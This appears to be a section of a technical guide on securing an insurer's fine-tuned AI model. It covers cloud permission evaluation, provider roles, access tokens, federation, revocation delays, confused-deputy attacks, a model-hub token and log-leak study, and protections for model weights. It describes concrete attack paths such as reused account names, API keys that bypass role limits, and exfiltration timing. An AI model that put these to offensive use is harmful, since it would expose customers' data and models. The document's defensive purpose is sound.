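Once the insurer has written its policies, the cloud provider's software has to combine them. Within one account, the unit in which a customer keeps its cloud resources, AWS applies the rules described earlier, including refusal by default, roughly in this order:

1. It looks for an explicit denial in all the policies that apply. If it finds one, it refuses the request.
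2. It checks any organization-wide policies. These set the most that anyone in an account may do, and if they don't allow the action, it refuses the request.
3. It checks the resource's own policy and the requester's permission set. For most resources, permission in either one is enough.
4. It checks any limits on the requester's identity or current session.

The last two steps can interact unexpectedly. A "permissions boundary" sets a ceiling on what an identity can do, but that ceiling doesn't apply to every request. If a bucket's policy grants access directly to the session in which a job is running, AWS allows the request even if the boundary doesn't include it. The insurer should therefore explicitly deny anything that must never happen, such as the fine-tuning job writing to its own training data.

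A request from one account for a resource in another needs permission from both accounts. AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of Carlos, a developer who tries to save a file to a bucket in another account. He first picks the production logs bucket by mistake, and AWS refuses because his role explicitly denies access to any bucket with "log" in its name. He then tries the production bucket, and AWS saves the file because his role allows it and the bucket's policy names his role. The denial uses wildcards, so it would also match a bucket called "catalog".

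The insurer's fine-tuning job could work the same way. If the job runs in the platform provider's account and the claims files are in a bucket in the insurer's account, both companies must allow the job to read the bucket.

ChatGPT combines permissions differently from AWS. According to OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT*, a role can set a feature to "On", "Off" or "Default", which follows the workspace setting. If one of a member's roles sets web search to "Off" and another sets it to "On", the member can search the web, because "Off" only means that the role doesn't grant the feature. An administrator used to AWS might add a restrictive role for contractors and wrongly assume that it overrides their other roles. The exception is Lockdown Mode, a special security role whose restrictions apply even if another role grants the feature.

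### Two reasonable policies that expose a bucket

Requiring both accounts to agree protects the insurer only if at least one of them specifies who gets access. Suppose the platform provider creates a new identity for each fine-tuning run. To avoid updating its bucket policy every time, the insurer allows the platform provider's whole account to read the training bucket, which AWS permits. The insurer then trusts the platform provider to decide which of its programs need the files.

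A developer at the platform provider writes a program that measures how much storage each project uses. The program has to read files in many buckets, and new buckets appear every week, so the developer allows it to read from any bucket. The developer assumes that other companies' buckets are safe because those companies' policies block the program.

An intruder then takes over the reporting program and requests a claims file. AWS checks the platform provider's account, where the program has permission to read any bucket. It also checks the insurer's account, where the bucket's policy admits anyone with permission from the platform provider's account. No policy denies the request, so AWS releases the file. The intruder can get files the same way from every other customer that wrote a similar bucket policy.

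Each company relied on the other to be specific, and a reviewer who saw only one policy could easily have approved it. Either company could have prevented the theft. The platform provider could have listed the buckets that the program needed. The insurer could have asked for one permanent role for all its fine-tuning runs and named only that role in the bucket's policy, as AWS does in the example with Carlos. The second fix is more dependable for the insurer because it can check its own policy but can't see the permissions in the platform provider's account.

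Encryption can add another check. On AWS, an encryption key's policy must explicitly allow access to the key, even within a single account. If the insurer encrypts the claims files with its own key and lets only the fine-tuning role use that key, the reporting program can't decrypt the files, however broad its storage permissions.

It is hard to know how common such combinations are. Yeboah-Duako and Datta show that overly broad permissions for programs are widespread, but they leave out policies attached to resources, so their figures cover only the platform provider's half of this case.

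### What providers let customers restrict

The insurer can put its table into practice only if its provider has a setting for each row. Bedrock has one for nearly every row. It treats fine-tuning and deployment as separate actions, so the insurer can allow a data scientist to fine-tune a model but not deploy it. Starting a job also involves passing it a role, and the insurer should restrict this as in Alice's case.

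OpenAI's developer platform has separate permissions for files, fine-tuning jobs and model requests, which customers can combine into custom roles. OpenAI lists no separate permission for deploying a fine-tuned model. If the insurer used this platform, it would have to control releases in its own application by restricting who can change which model the application queries.

Microsoft's built-in roles for Foundry are coarser. Fine-tuning requires permission both to work with data and to manage resources, and Microsoft says Foundry Owner is the only built-in role with both. A Foundry Owner can also deploy models, publish agents and assign certain roles to others. A customer can combine two smaller roles instead, but the person who fine-tunes can still deploy models. A built-in role for Azure OpenAI, another Microsoft service, likewise lets one person upload training data, fine-tune models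 and deploy them. Microsoft lets customers write custom roles, so the insurer should try to write a narrower one before accepting the built-in roles.

Permission to read data often covers everything in a project. OpenAI's file permissions distinguish reading from writing but not one file from another, so someone who needs to read a harmless test file can also read any claims files in the same project. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes a similar boundary, in which files belong to a workspace and an API key limited to one workspace can't use files in another. With either provider, the insurer should keep the claims files in a project or workspace of their own.

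Role names can also be misleading. OpenAI's preset "reader" role for an organization includes permission to write files and create fine-tuning jobs. An administrator who assigned it to an outside auditor because of its name would let the auditor alter training data.

Some restrictions stop working when the user switches from a personal login to an API key. In Foundry, a key gives full access regardless of the user's role. Microsoft's sample custom role, meant "to only allow building Agents", includes an action that lists the account's keys. If the account accepts keys, someone with this role could look one up and use it to bypass the role's limits.

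Anthropic's "Limited Developer" role has a comparable gap. People with this role can't download or delete files on the files page of the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for managing its API. The restriction doesn't apply to the API itself, and Anthropic's *Claude Console roles and permissions* confirms that Limited Developers can manage API keys. The restriction may prevent accidents, but it won't stop someone from deliberately using the API to get the files.

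OpenAI is stricter about keys for its developer platform. A request succeeds only if both the key and the user's role in the project include the required permission, so a user can't gain access by creating a more powerful key.

A person removed from a workspace may still have access to it. Anthropic's older workspace keys have no individual owner and keep working after the member who created them leaves, while personal keys stop working. The insurer should replace any workspace key that a departing employee could have copied.

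OpenAI advises customers to test new roles from a non-owner account and to allow up to 30 minutes for changes to take effect. The insurer should run these tests through both the API and the website. The tests should include actions that ought to fail, such as using a data scientist's test account to deploy a model and to read a file from another project.

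## Checking a request that crosses several companies

A claims handler who clicks a button in the insurer's application starts a series of requests between companies. Each company checks the credential it receives, but that credential usually identifies the program that sent the request, not the person who clicked. A file can therefore reach the wrong person even when every permission works as written.

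### One request from sign-in to storage

Suppose Dana, who works at the northern branch, opens claim 4471 and requests a fraud score. She has signed in through the insurer's identity provider, the system that authenticates staff and confirms their identity to other services. The application sends the platform the text of the claim and the location of a scanned repair invoice in the insurer's storage. The platform passes both to the program that runs the fine-tuned model. The program fetches the invoice, gives it to the model and returns the score.

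The credentials in such a chain typically look like this:

| Step | Credential | What it proves | Who checks it | What information is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana signs in | Password and a code from her phone | She is probably Dana | Identity provider | None yet |
| Dana opens the application | Signed identity token | The identity provider authenticated Dana | Application | Later changes, such as a move to another branch |
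| The application queries the platform | The application's API key or access token | The request comes from the insurer's application | Platform | Dana's identity and branch |
| The platform calls the program that runs the model | The platform's internal service identity | The request came through the platform | Program that runs the model | The application's identity, and the tenant's unless the platform adds it |
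| That program fetches the invoice | Temporary credential for a role in the insurer's cloud account | The platform may use that role | Storage service | Which tenant, application and user caused the request |

The model does not check credentials. It receives a claim and an invoice and produces a score, so the programs around it have to make every access decision.

The storage service receives only the platform's role, so it can't catch a mistake in the application's check. Its log won't include Dana's name. To trace the read back to her, an investigator would need the application's log and a request number that appears in both logs.

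The application could include Dana's name in its request, but that proves little, because anyone with the application's credential could write any name. Forwarding her identity token would be stronger evidence, but the identity provider issued that token for the application. A platform that accepts tokens meant for other services creates a new weakness, described below. A better method is to exchange her token for a new one issued for the platform. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), describes token services that do this. The exchange helps only if the platform or the storage service has rules about individual claims handlers. Otherwise, only the application's check can stop Dana.

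### The fields of an access token

An access token is a short piece of data that its issuer has signed cryptographically. The recipient verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, so it can detect any alteration without contacting the issuer. The signature doesn't hide the contents, and by default anyone who gets a copy of the token can use it.

Suppose the application's token names the platform's token service as the issuer and the insurer's claims application as the subject. The other fields limit where, how and when the application can use it:

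| Field | Example | What an attacker can do if the platform doesn't check it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The platform's token service | Sign a token with their own key and claim to be the insurer's application |
| Intended recipient ("audience") | The platform's model interface | Take a token that the application sent to another service and use it here |
| Scope | Query the fraud model | Use a token meant for queries to export or delete the model |
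| Expiry | 10:00 today | Use an old token found in a log or backup |

Checking the issuer includes checking that the signing key has authority over the accounts being accessed. The intruders in a 2023 attack on email accounts hosted by Microsoft had stolen a key meant for signing tokens in Microsoft's commercial environment. As Galluzzo and Regenscheid recount, the email service also accepted tokens signed with that key for enterprise and government accounts, and the intruders took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The signatures were mathematically valid, but the service should have rejected the tokens because the key belonged to a different environment.

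A thief with a signing key can fill in the other fields freely, so the remaining protection is to limit what each key can sign for. The NIST draft tells providers to restrict each key to the smallest reasonable group of customers. It recommends replacing a key within 30 days if several tenants share it, and within three months if it serves a single tenant. The insurer should therefore ask whether the platform uses the same signing key for all its tenants.

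An unchecked recipient field is dangerous even if nobody steals a token. For example, the application might also use a document-scanning company and send it a token. If the platform ignores the recipient field, an employee of that company could use the token to query the insurer's model. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require services to reject tokens with a missing or incorrect recipient, and recommend raising an alert immediately.

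A stolen token passes all four checks until it expires. One remedy is proof of possession, in which the program must also show that it holds a private key linked to the token. A thief who finds the token in a log doesn't have that key. Providers can also accept tokens only from registered devices or network addresses. The NIST draft advises against basing an access decision on a valid token alone, but doesn't prohibit it.

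### Getting a credential without a stored key

The application must prove its identity before it can get its first access token. The older approach is an API key, a long random string that the platform creates and someone copies into the application's settings. Any copy can be stolen, and copies tend to end up in backups, in code repositories and on employees' laptops.

Workload identity federation removes the need for this key. The cloud provider runs the machine that the application is on, so it can vouch for the application to another company. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this method to customers whose programs run in other companies' clouds. In Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, an administrator first registers the cloud provider as a trusted issuer, creates a service identity at Anthropic and writes a rule that connects the two. The exchange then works as follows:

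1. The cloud provider gives the program a signed identity token that describes which program it is.
2. The program sends this token to Anthropic and specifies which rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and compares the token's fields with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for the service identity, valid for an hour by default.
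5. The program includes the access token in its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

A thief who copies the application's settings now gets a few identification numbers and no lasting secret, but one who takes over the running program can still request tokens. The insurer also depends more on the cloud provider's identity system, because anyone who can forge that system's tokens can get access at Anthropic too.

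The rule needs to be as narrow as possible. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example with GitHub, a service that stores code and runs automated jobs on it. One condition accepts any job from a particular code repository. On its own, it would accept jobs from every branch (a separate line of work on the code), so a contractor who could run a job on a test branch might get the production credential. The example therefore also requires the job to come from the main branch. The insurer's earlier rule was also too broad, because it opened the bucket to the platform provider's whole account.

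Federation doesn't necessarily reduce what a program can do. Anthropic's default scope gives the new token the same access as an API key for the same workspace, so switching from keys to tokens shortens the credential's life without changing its permissions. OpenAI lets administrators give a token fewer permissions than the service identity has. If two rules match the same request, OpenAI rejects it instead of combining their permissions.

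An old API key can also keep the switch to federation from taking effect. Anthropic's software libraries check the program's environment for an API key before they try federation, so a forgotten key takes priority without any warning. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tries federation first. An administrator who knows only one of these products could easily misconfigure the other. Anthropic's instructions for switching end with deleting the old key. This step matters most because any program that still depends on the key will then fail visibly.

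### Long-lived keys and short-lived tokens

If a thief steals a credential at a random moment in its life, a 90-day key will work for another 45 days on average, and a one-hour token for another 30 minutes. The Cloud Security Alliance advises all companies in an AI service to use short-lived credentials where possible, and the NIST draft recommends that access tokens last at most one hour.

The ratio overstates the benefit in some cases. An intruder who stays inside the application can get a new token every hour, and half an hour may be enough to copy a fine-tuned model. Short lifetimes protect best against copies of a token that surface later, such as in a log that someone reads the following week.

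Another benefit is being able to tell which program made a request. Several programs often share one API key, and the platform's records then can't distinguish between them. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, each program can instead have its own identity, roles and audit trail. Keys can also offer some of this if each belongs to a single program, which the Cloud Security Alliance requires of platform providers.

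#### Outages

An API key keeps working when the system that issued it is down. A program that uses short-lived tokens has to keep getting new ones from the issuer, and it stops if a new token doesn't arrive before the old one expires.

Anthropic's libraries reduce this risk by trying to replace a token before it expires. If a token is valid from 9:00 to 10:00, the library first tries to replace it at 9:58. If Anthropic's token service is unreachable, the program continues with the old token, but if another attempt fails at 9:59:30, the program gets an error. An outage from 9:05 to 9:55 would therefore not affect a running program, but one from 9:57 to 10:00 would stop it. With five-minute tokens, any outage of five minutes or more would stop every program that uses them.

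Anthropic lets customers set the lifetime anywhere from one minute to 24 hours. A longer lifetime helps programs keep working during outages, but it gives a thief the same amount of extra time. The insurer could reasonably choose an hour for fraud scores, which staff need all day, and a few minutes for exporting a model, which can wait until the issuer recovers.

#### Delays in revocation

Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. A platform usually looks up an API key in its own records each time a program uses it, so deleting the key can take effect almost at once. A service that receives a signed token typically checks it without contacting the issuer. This makes tokens fast to check and useful between companies, but the issuer may have no way to cancel one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that immediate revocation everywhere "is not always possible" with such tokens.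 If the insurer knows that a credential has been stolen, it may be able to stop a 90-day key sooner than a one-hour token.

Federation can add to the delay because the program holds two tokens in turn. Anthropic limits its access token to the lifetime in the rule or twice the time left on the cloud provider's identity token, whichever is shorter. Suppose the rule's lifetime and the identity token's lifetime are both normally an hour, and an intruder in the program gets a new identity token at 12:00. At 12:01 the insurer notices and disables the program's identity at the cloud provider. The intruder still holds the identity token and exchanges it for an access token at 12:30, when the identity token has 30 minutes left. Twice that is an hour, so the access token works until 13:30, 89 minutes after the insurer disabled the identity.

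The insurer can shorten this by disabling the identity at the cloud provider and also removing the rule at Anthropic. The exchange at 12:30 would then fail, leaving the intruder with only the access tokens they already held.

OpenAI keeps copies of an issuer's public keys for ten minutes, so it may trust a stolen signing key for up to that long after the issuer withdraws it. When customers upload the public keys themselves, OpenAI relies on the uploaded set until someone replaces it.

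Two draft internet standards would speed up revocation, one by letting issuers publish the status of their tokens. A service that checks this status on every request would learn of a revocation sooner, but it would again depend on the issuer being available. Under the NIST draft, providers must tell customers how revocation works and how far it extends. The insurer should ask for the maximum number of minutes a revoked credential could keep working, then test the answer by revoking a credential and continuing to use it.

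### The confused deputy

A platform can verify every token correctly and still give one customer's data to another. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines this weakness as someone who lacks permission for an action getting a more privileged party to perform it. The privileged party is the "deputy", and it is "confused" about whose permission it is using.

The insurer's arrangement with the platform is open to this attack. The insurer has created a role in its own cloud account that can read invoices, and the role's trust policy lets the platform provider use it to fetch them. Other customers have set up similar roles in their own accounts, and each customer enters its role's identifier on the platform's settings page.

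Suppose a second tenant of the platform wants the insurer's invoices. On its own settings page, it enters the identifier of the insurer's role, which it may have seen in an error message or an old support request. It then asks the platform to process an invoice in the insurer's storage. The platform requests the insurer's role from the cloud provider, which issues a temporary credential because the trust policy allows the platform provider to use the role. The platform fetches the invoice and returns the results to the second tenant.

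The attack works because the cloud provider can't tell which tenant the platform is working for. The provider correctly identifies the platform, and the role has permission to read the invoice, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a credential or forge a token.

The standard defence is to include an identifier for the customer in the request. AWS calls it an "external ID". The platform gives every customer a different ID and includes it whenever it requests a role for that customer. The insurer's trust policy allows the platform to use the role only with the insurer's ID. If the second tenant gives the platform the name of the insurer's role, the platform sends the second tenant's ID, and the cloud provider refuses the request.

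This works only if the platform chooses the ID based on the signed-in tenant. If customers could type in an ID, the second tenant could enter the insurer's. The ID doesn't need to be secret, because knowing it doesn't let another tenant make the platform send it. The condition is optional on AWS, so the insurer has to add it to its trust policy. The platform provider can check for this by requesting each customer's role without an ID. If a request succeeds, that customer's policy is missing the condition.

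When the deputy is one of the cloud provider's own services, AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* recommends conditions on the account and the specific resource that the service is working for. A sample policy for a different AWS service requires a request to meet both conditions. The optional account condition in Amazon's template for the fine-tuning role serves the same purpose, and the insurer should always include it.

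An external ID separates tenants from each other but not users within one tenant. If Dana asks for a southern branch's invoice, the platform correctly sends the insurer's ID and the storage service releases the file. The application is then the confused deputy, because it uses its own broad access on behalf of someone who lacks permission.

### Tokens and logs on model hubs

Model hubs are websites where people share AI models and run small applications built on them. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied 972,546 public applications on three hubs, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. Hugging Face hosted 938,602 of them, Replicate 25,340 and ModelScope 8,604, so the totals mostly describe Hugging Face.

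#### Access to private applications

Hugging Face uses signed tokens to control who can open a private application. These tokens lasted 24 hours and kept working after the owner deleted the application. Hugging Face also let new users register the names of deleted accounts. Gu and colleagues combined these facts into an attack:

1. The attacker guesses which account name an organization will register and what it will call its application.
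2. The attacker registers that account, creates a private application with that name and gets a token for it.
3. The attacker deletes the application and the account, which frees the name.
4. The organization registers the name and creates its own private application, which the attacker's token can open.

The organization has to do this within 24 hours, but the attacker can repeat the first steps with free accounts until it does. After that, the attacker can no longer renew the token in this way, so the access lasts at most a day, which is long enough to copy a model. The attack works because the token identifies an application by a name that can pass to a new owner. An identifier that the hub never reused would have prevented the attack, even without a way to revoke tokens.

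To find out how easily an attacker could guess the names, the researchers compared Hugging Face with GitHub. Of 8,462 organizations with applications on Hugging Face, 4,329 (51%) had the same account name as an organization on GitHub. Application names are harder to guess, because only 515 (4.9%) of these organizations' 10,548 applications had exactly the same name as one of the organization's GitHub repositories. Gu and colleagues consider the overlap substantial. The attack is practical against some organizations, such as Mozilla's AI group, where seven of ten names matched, but would usually fail against an organization chosen at random. The researchers tested the weakness only on their own accounts.

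#### Publicly readable logs

A running application writes a log of events and errors. Hugging Face showed the button for opening this log only to the application's developers. However, any Hugging Face user could get a token for a public application through the programming interface, and that token also opened the log. On Replicate, a reader needed a random 26-character identifier, so outsiders could read only logs whose identifiers developers had shared. ModelScope let only administrators read logs.

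The logs sometimes contained passwords and API keys. The researchers' software flagged 936 Hugging Face applications that appeared to log such secrets, although the developers had followed the official advice to keep them out of the code. The researchers checked 500 of these applications by hand and confirmed 94 leaks, or 18.8%. At that rate, about 176 of the 936 would have leaks, out of 132,853 applications on Hugging Face that use secrets.

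The true number could be somewhat higher. The false alarms included applications that log a key only when a request fails, and some of those may eventually leak it. The software also missed two leaks among 100 other high-risk applications that the researchers examined. On Replicate, they confirmed no leaks of this kind in the 3,772 applications whose logs they could read.

Some logs contained the hub's own access tokens because Hugging Face put them in the application's web address, and common web server software records every address it receives. The tokens were most dangerous for applications in Dev Mode, which lets developers edit a running application remotely. Of 1,807 public applications in this mode, 15 had tokens in their logs. An attacker who read one in time could change the application's code and steal its secrets.

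Although there were only fifteen cases, the default setting that caused them spreads easily. Hugging Face's own training application, AutoTrain, used this setting, and developers had made 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain. A copy becomes open to this kind of takeover when its developer turns on Dev Mode.

Users' data ended up in the logs as well. Using automated analysis, Gu and colleagues identified 9,372 applications that record what users type, including 62 that record medical information and 138 that record credentials such as OpenAI API keys. An employee of the insurer who tried a public application with a real claim could have exposed that claim to every Hugging Face user.

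The study measured only public applications, so its percentages don't apply to private services like the insurer's. Hugging Face fixed several of the problems and paid the researchers $2,369, but the logs were still exposed when they wrote the paper. They recommend restricting each application's logs to its owners and masking secrets automatically, as some software-building services already do. The insurer can ask its platform provider for both measures and keep tokens out of web addresses in its own application.

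## Restricting access to model weights

Nobody in the insurer's permission table has standing permission to export the fraud model, but the deployment service still has to read its weights. A model produces an answer by combining the input with its weights, so every machine that runs it needs the weights in memory, normally unencrypted. Encrypting the stored file protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against an intruder who controls a machine while it runs the model.

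In a shared service, those machines often belong to another company, and a busy service runs many copies of the model at once. RAND's (2024) report on protecting weights, which draws on interviews with 32 experts, distinguishes five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and use on another organization's machines. Each setting may have its own copies, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected one. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes targeting forgotten, less secure copies. By 2024, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly.

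Some features of model weights make them easier to guard. The files for the largest models are big, which makes copying slower and easier to notice. Most people who work with a model only send it queries and don't need to read its weights, so a company can put a restricted interface between its staff and the file. It can't do this as easily for the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which many engineers need to know and any of them could remember.

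### RAND's five security levels

The right amount of protection depends on who is likely to attack. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, access logs, a guarded data centre |
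| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An interface that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network |

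SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a company could have strong passwords, encrypted disks and regular outside testing and still lose its weights to one employee. At SL3, RAND mainly recommends giving fewer people access and making it difficult for those who still have it to copy anything. It also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a capable attacker will get through some of them.

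RAND's experts agreed less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to a few dozen people or fewer. RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, not a standard. In 2024, it judged that no company could yet reach SL5.

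SL3 is a reasonable target for the insurer's fraud model because fraud rings and dishonest employees are the most likely thieves. States may also try to steal the general model it is built on. If the platform provider stores both models on the same systems, it has to protect those systems to the level the general model needs.

### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) turns the highest security level, SL5, into specific requirements. It is a first draft, written for a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that a company could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years, a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

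The draft places the weights in a "weight enclave", a sealed section of a network that itself has no connection to the outside world. Each enclave must fit in one building and contain only systems that need direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and answering queries.

The enclave runs only programs that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside it, which prevents those with legitimate access to the weights from copying them with a few lines of code. Experiments that need more freedom run elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with few privileges. According to the draft, AI models are expected to write and run many of these experiments.

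Operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Two authorized people must also be present whenever anyone is in the secure rooms. These rules partly compensate for the limits of private background checks. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a company can vet its staff well enough against foreign intelligence services without government help.

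A company couldn't run the insurer's service under these rules, because nobody outside the isolated network could reach the model. The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its best models to automate its own research. RAND makes an exception to full isolation for models in live use and calls for more research into how to protect them at SL5. A developer could keep its strongest unreleased model in an enclave and offer older ones through ordinary cloud platforms, but the older ones would have weaker protection.

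The draft also has the company's own security officers certify secure buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. A customer or regulator would have good reason to want an outside inspection.

### What a bandwidth limit can and cannot stop

The enclave also has a hardware limit on how much data can leave it per second. The limit applies even if an intruder has taken over the software and nobody has noticed. The minimum time to copy a model over the network is its size in bits divided by the permitted rate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits:

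- At 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

The same limits protect smaller files much less:

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 7 gigabytes | 56 seconds | 16 hours |
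| Small add-on from fine-tuning | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |

The last row matters to the insurer because some fine-tuning methods leave the general model unchanged and store the results of the training in a small separate file. A thief who already has the general model, or can download it legally, needs only that file.

A limit on output bandwidth must leave room for legitimate answers. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave can send out 125,000 bytes each second, or roughly 31,000 tokens (pieces of words) at four bytes per token. If each user receives 50 tokens per second, about 600 people can use the model at once. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a public service with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them very useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely disrupt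 legitimate work. The arithmetic suggests that both groups could be right, but about different services.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarizing results inside the enclave. They haven't chosen a number for the limit, which would depend on the model's size and the expected attacker.

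A thief could cut the 93 days to 46 by storing each parameter in half a byte, though this would make the model somewhat worse. If a company runs the same model in ten enclaves, each with its own limit, an intruder in all ten could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in about nine days. The company therefore needs to set one limit for all copies together and look for slow, steady transfers, because a three-month delay achieves little if nobody is monitoring for theft.

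The network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. The draft requires companies to use encrypted disks for any transfer too large for the limit, so such disks will exist. A thief who has one needs only the encryption key, and a 256-bit key would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in about a quarter of a millisecond. The key therefore needs as much protection as the weights.

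### Releasing a key only to approved software

Few companies can build an enclave, and a model provider that uses someone else's cloud does not control the building. Confidential computing offers some protection on rented machines. The processor runs a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where it encrypts the program's memory and prevents the machine's operating system and administrators from reading it.

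RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next important step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not ready for live services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites a Microsoft service that runs language models this way and a design published by Anthropic, and concludes that the method is becoming practical for large language models.

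The model provider still needs to know that its weights will go to the right program. Attestation supplies signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running. A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. The model provider encrypts the weights and uploads the encrypted file. It keeps the decryption key in a key service outside the platform provider's control.
2. The platform provider starts the program that will run the model in a protected area. The processor calculates a "measurement", a cryptographic fingerprint of the program's initial code and settings.
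3. The key service sends the program a new random number.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, the random number and the temporary public key.
5. The key service checks that the signature leads back to the chip manufacturer, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the measurement is on its list of approved programs.
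6. If all three checks succeed, the key service encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The program uses its private key to recover the decryption key, then decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The temporary public key prevents the machine's operator from forwarding a genuine report and using the key that comes back, because only the program in the protected area has the matching private key. If anyone alters the program before it starts, the measurement changes and the key service refuses to release the key. A stolen administrator password therefore isn't enough to decrypt the weights with a different program.

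#### Who still has to be trusted

The model provider no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators, the operating system that controls the machine or the software that separates tenants. It still has to trust the chip manufacturer, the people who run the key service and the developers of the approved program. If that program contains a function that copies the weights to another server, the measurement will still match and the key service will release the key. Somebody still has to check that the program is safe, because attestation only shows which program is running.

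Who writes the approval list determines whom the system protects against. If the platform provider writes it, one of its engineers could approve an altered program and receive the key. For the general model, the model provider should control the list and either inspect the platform's program or supply its own. For the fine-tuned model, the insurer and the model provider both have something to lose, so the key service could require approval from both. The insurer probably can't review the code itself and would need an independent expert.

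The list also needs regular maintenance. Each software update produces a new measurement, and the platform can't start the new version until someone approves it. During an urgent repair, this creates pressure to approve code without reading it. Old versions have to come off the list promptly, or an intruder could start one with a known flaw and obtain the key with a genuine report.

#### Remaining attacks and costs

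An attacker can still exploit a flaw in the approved program after it has received the key. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial products are not meant to resist physical attacks. A data-centre technician with the right equipment could therefore still steal the weights. Someone who extracted a processor's signing key could also produce false reports on a different computer, and the key service would accept them until it stopped trusting that processor.

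AI services do most of their calculations on specialized chips called accelerators, which makes model weights harder to protect. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the machine's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the accelerator. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators to enforce access restrictions independently of the rest of the machine and to encrypt the data they exchange with each other.

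Even if an accelerator runs only signed code, a compromised machine could copy out the weights by requesting a series of operations that are harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies, neither of which is a standard feature. The accelerator could check that operations arrive in an approved order, or developers could combine operations into larger units and verify that no sequence of these units leaks data. The researchers are unsure whether either remedy will work for ordinary training and use.

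Engineers also can't investigate a faulty program in their usual way, by inspecting its memory. If the key service fails, programs that already have the key can continue, but new ones can't start. Withdrawing approval doesn't stop a running program, because it already has the key, so the model provider needs a separate way to shut it down.

Cryptographic methods could in principle avoid reliance on trusted hardware by computing directly on encrypted data. Bicakci considers these methods several orders of magnitude too slow for large language models, so attestation is the more practical choice despite its gaps.

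### Models that need a key to work

Attestation controls where a program may decrypt the weights, but it can't help after someone obtains a decrypted copy. Some researchers therefore try to change the model itself so that it gives useless answers without a secret key.

#### ADALOC

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes ADALOC, which relies on the finding that a small share of a network's weights has a large effect on its answers. The owner selects some of these weights, stores their positions and values as the key, and replaces them with zeros in the distributed copy. An authorized user puts the values back to make the model work again.

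Earlier locks of this kind often failed after fine-tuning, because it changed the remaining weights and restored much of the model's ability. ADALOC allows fine-tuning to change only the weights in the key. The rest stay the same, so the owner can send out a new key without redistributing the whole model.

Wang and colleagues tested six modest-sized image and language models, including ResNet-152 and BERT. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, the locked model got 1.02% right without the key, about the same as the 1% expected from random guessing. Under earlier locking methods, unauthorized users could still reach up to 87.01%. Authorized users got results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning.

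The assumed attacker has every weight in the locked copy, knows the architecture, and can retrain the model with a limited amount of suitable data, but can't break into the hardware that stores the key. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that finding the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years. However, a thief could use any replacement values that make the model work, and the other weights still hold most of the results of the expensive training. A thief with plenty of data and computing power might therefore repair the model for much less than it cost to train.

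An authorized user has to restore the missing weights to run the model. Anyone who can read the machine's memory at that point can copy the complete, unlocked version. ADALOC is most useful when combined with confidential computing, as protection for locked copies that leak from elsewhere.

#### A lock made from scaling factors

In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to restrict access to model weights without special hardware. They intend it for models that run on customers' phones and other devices.

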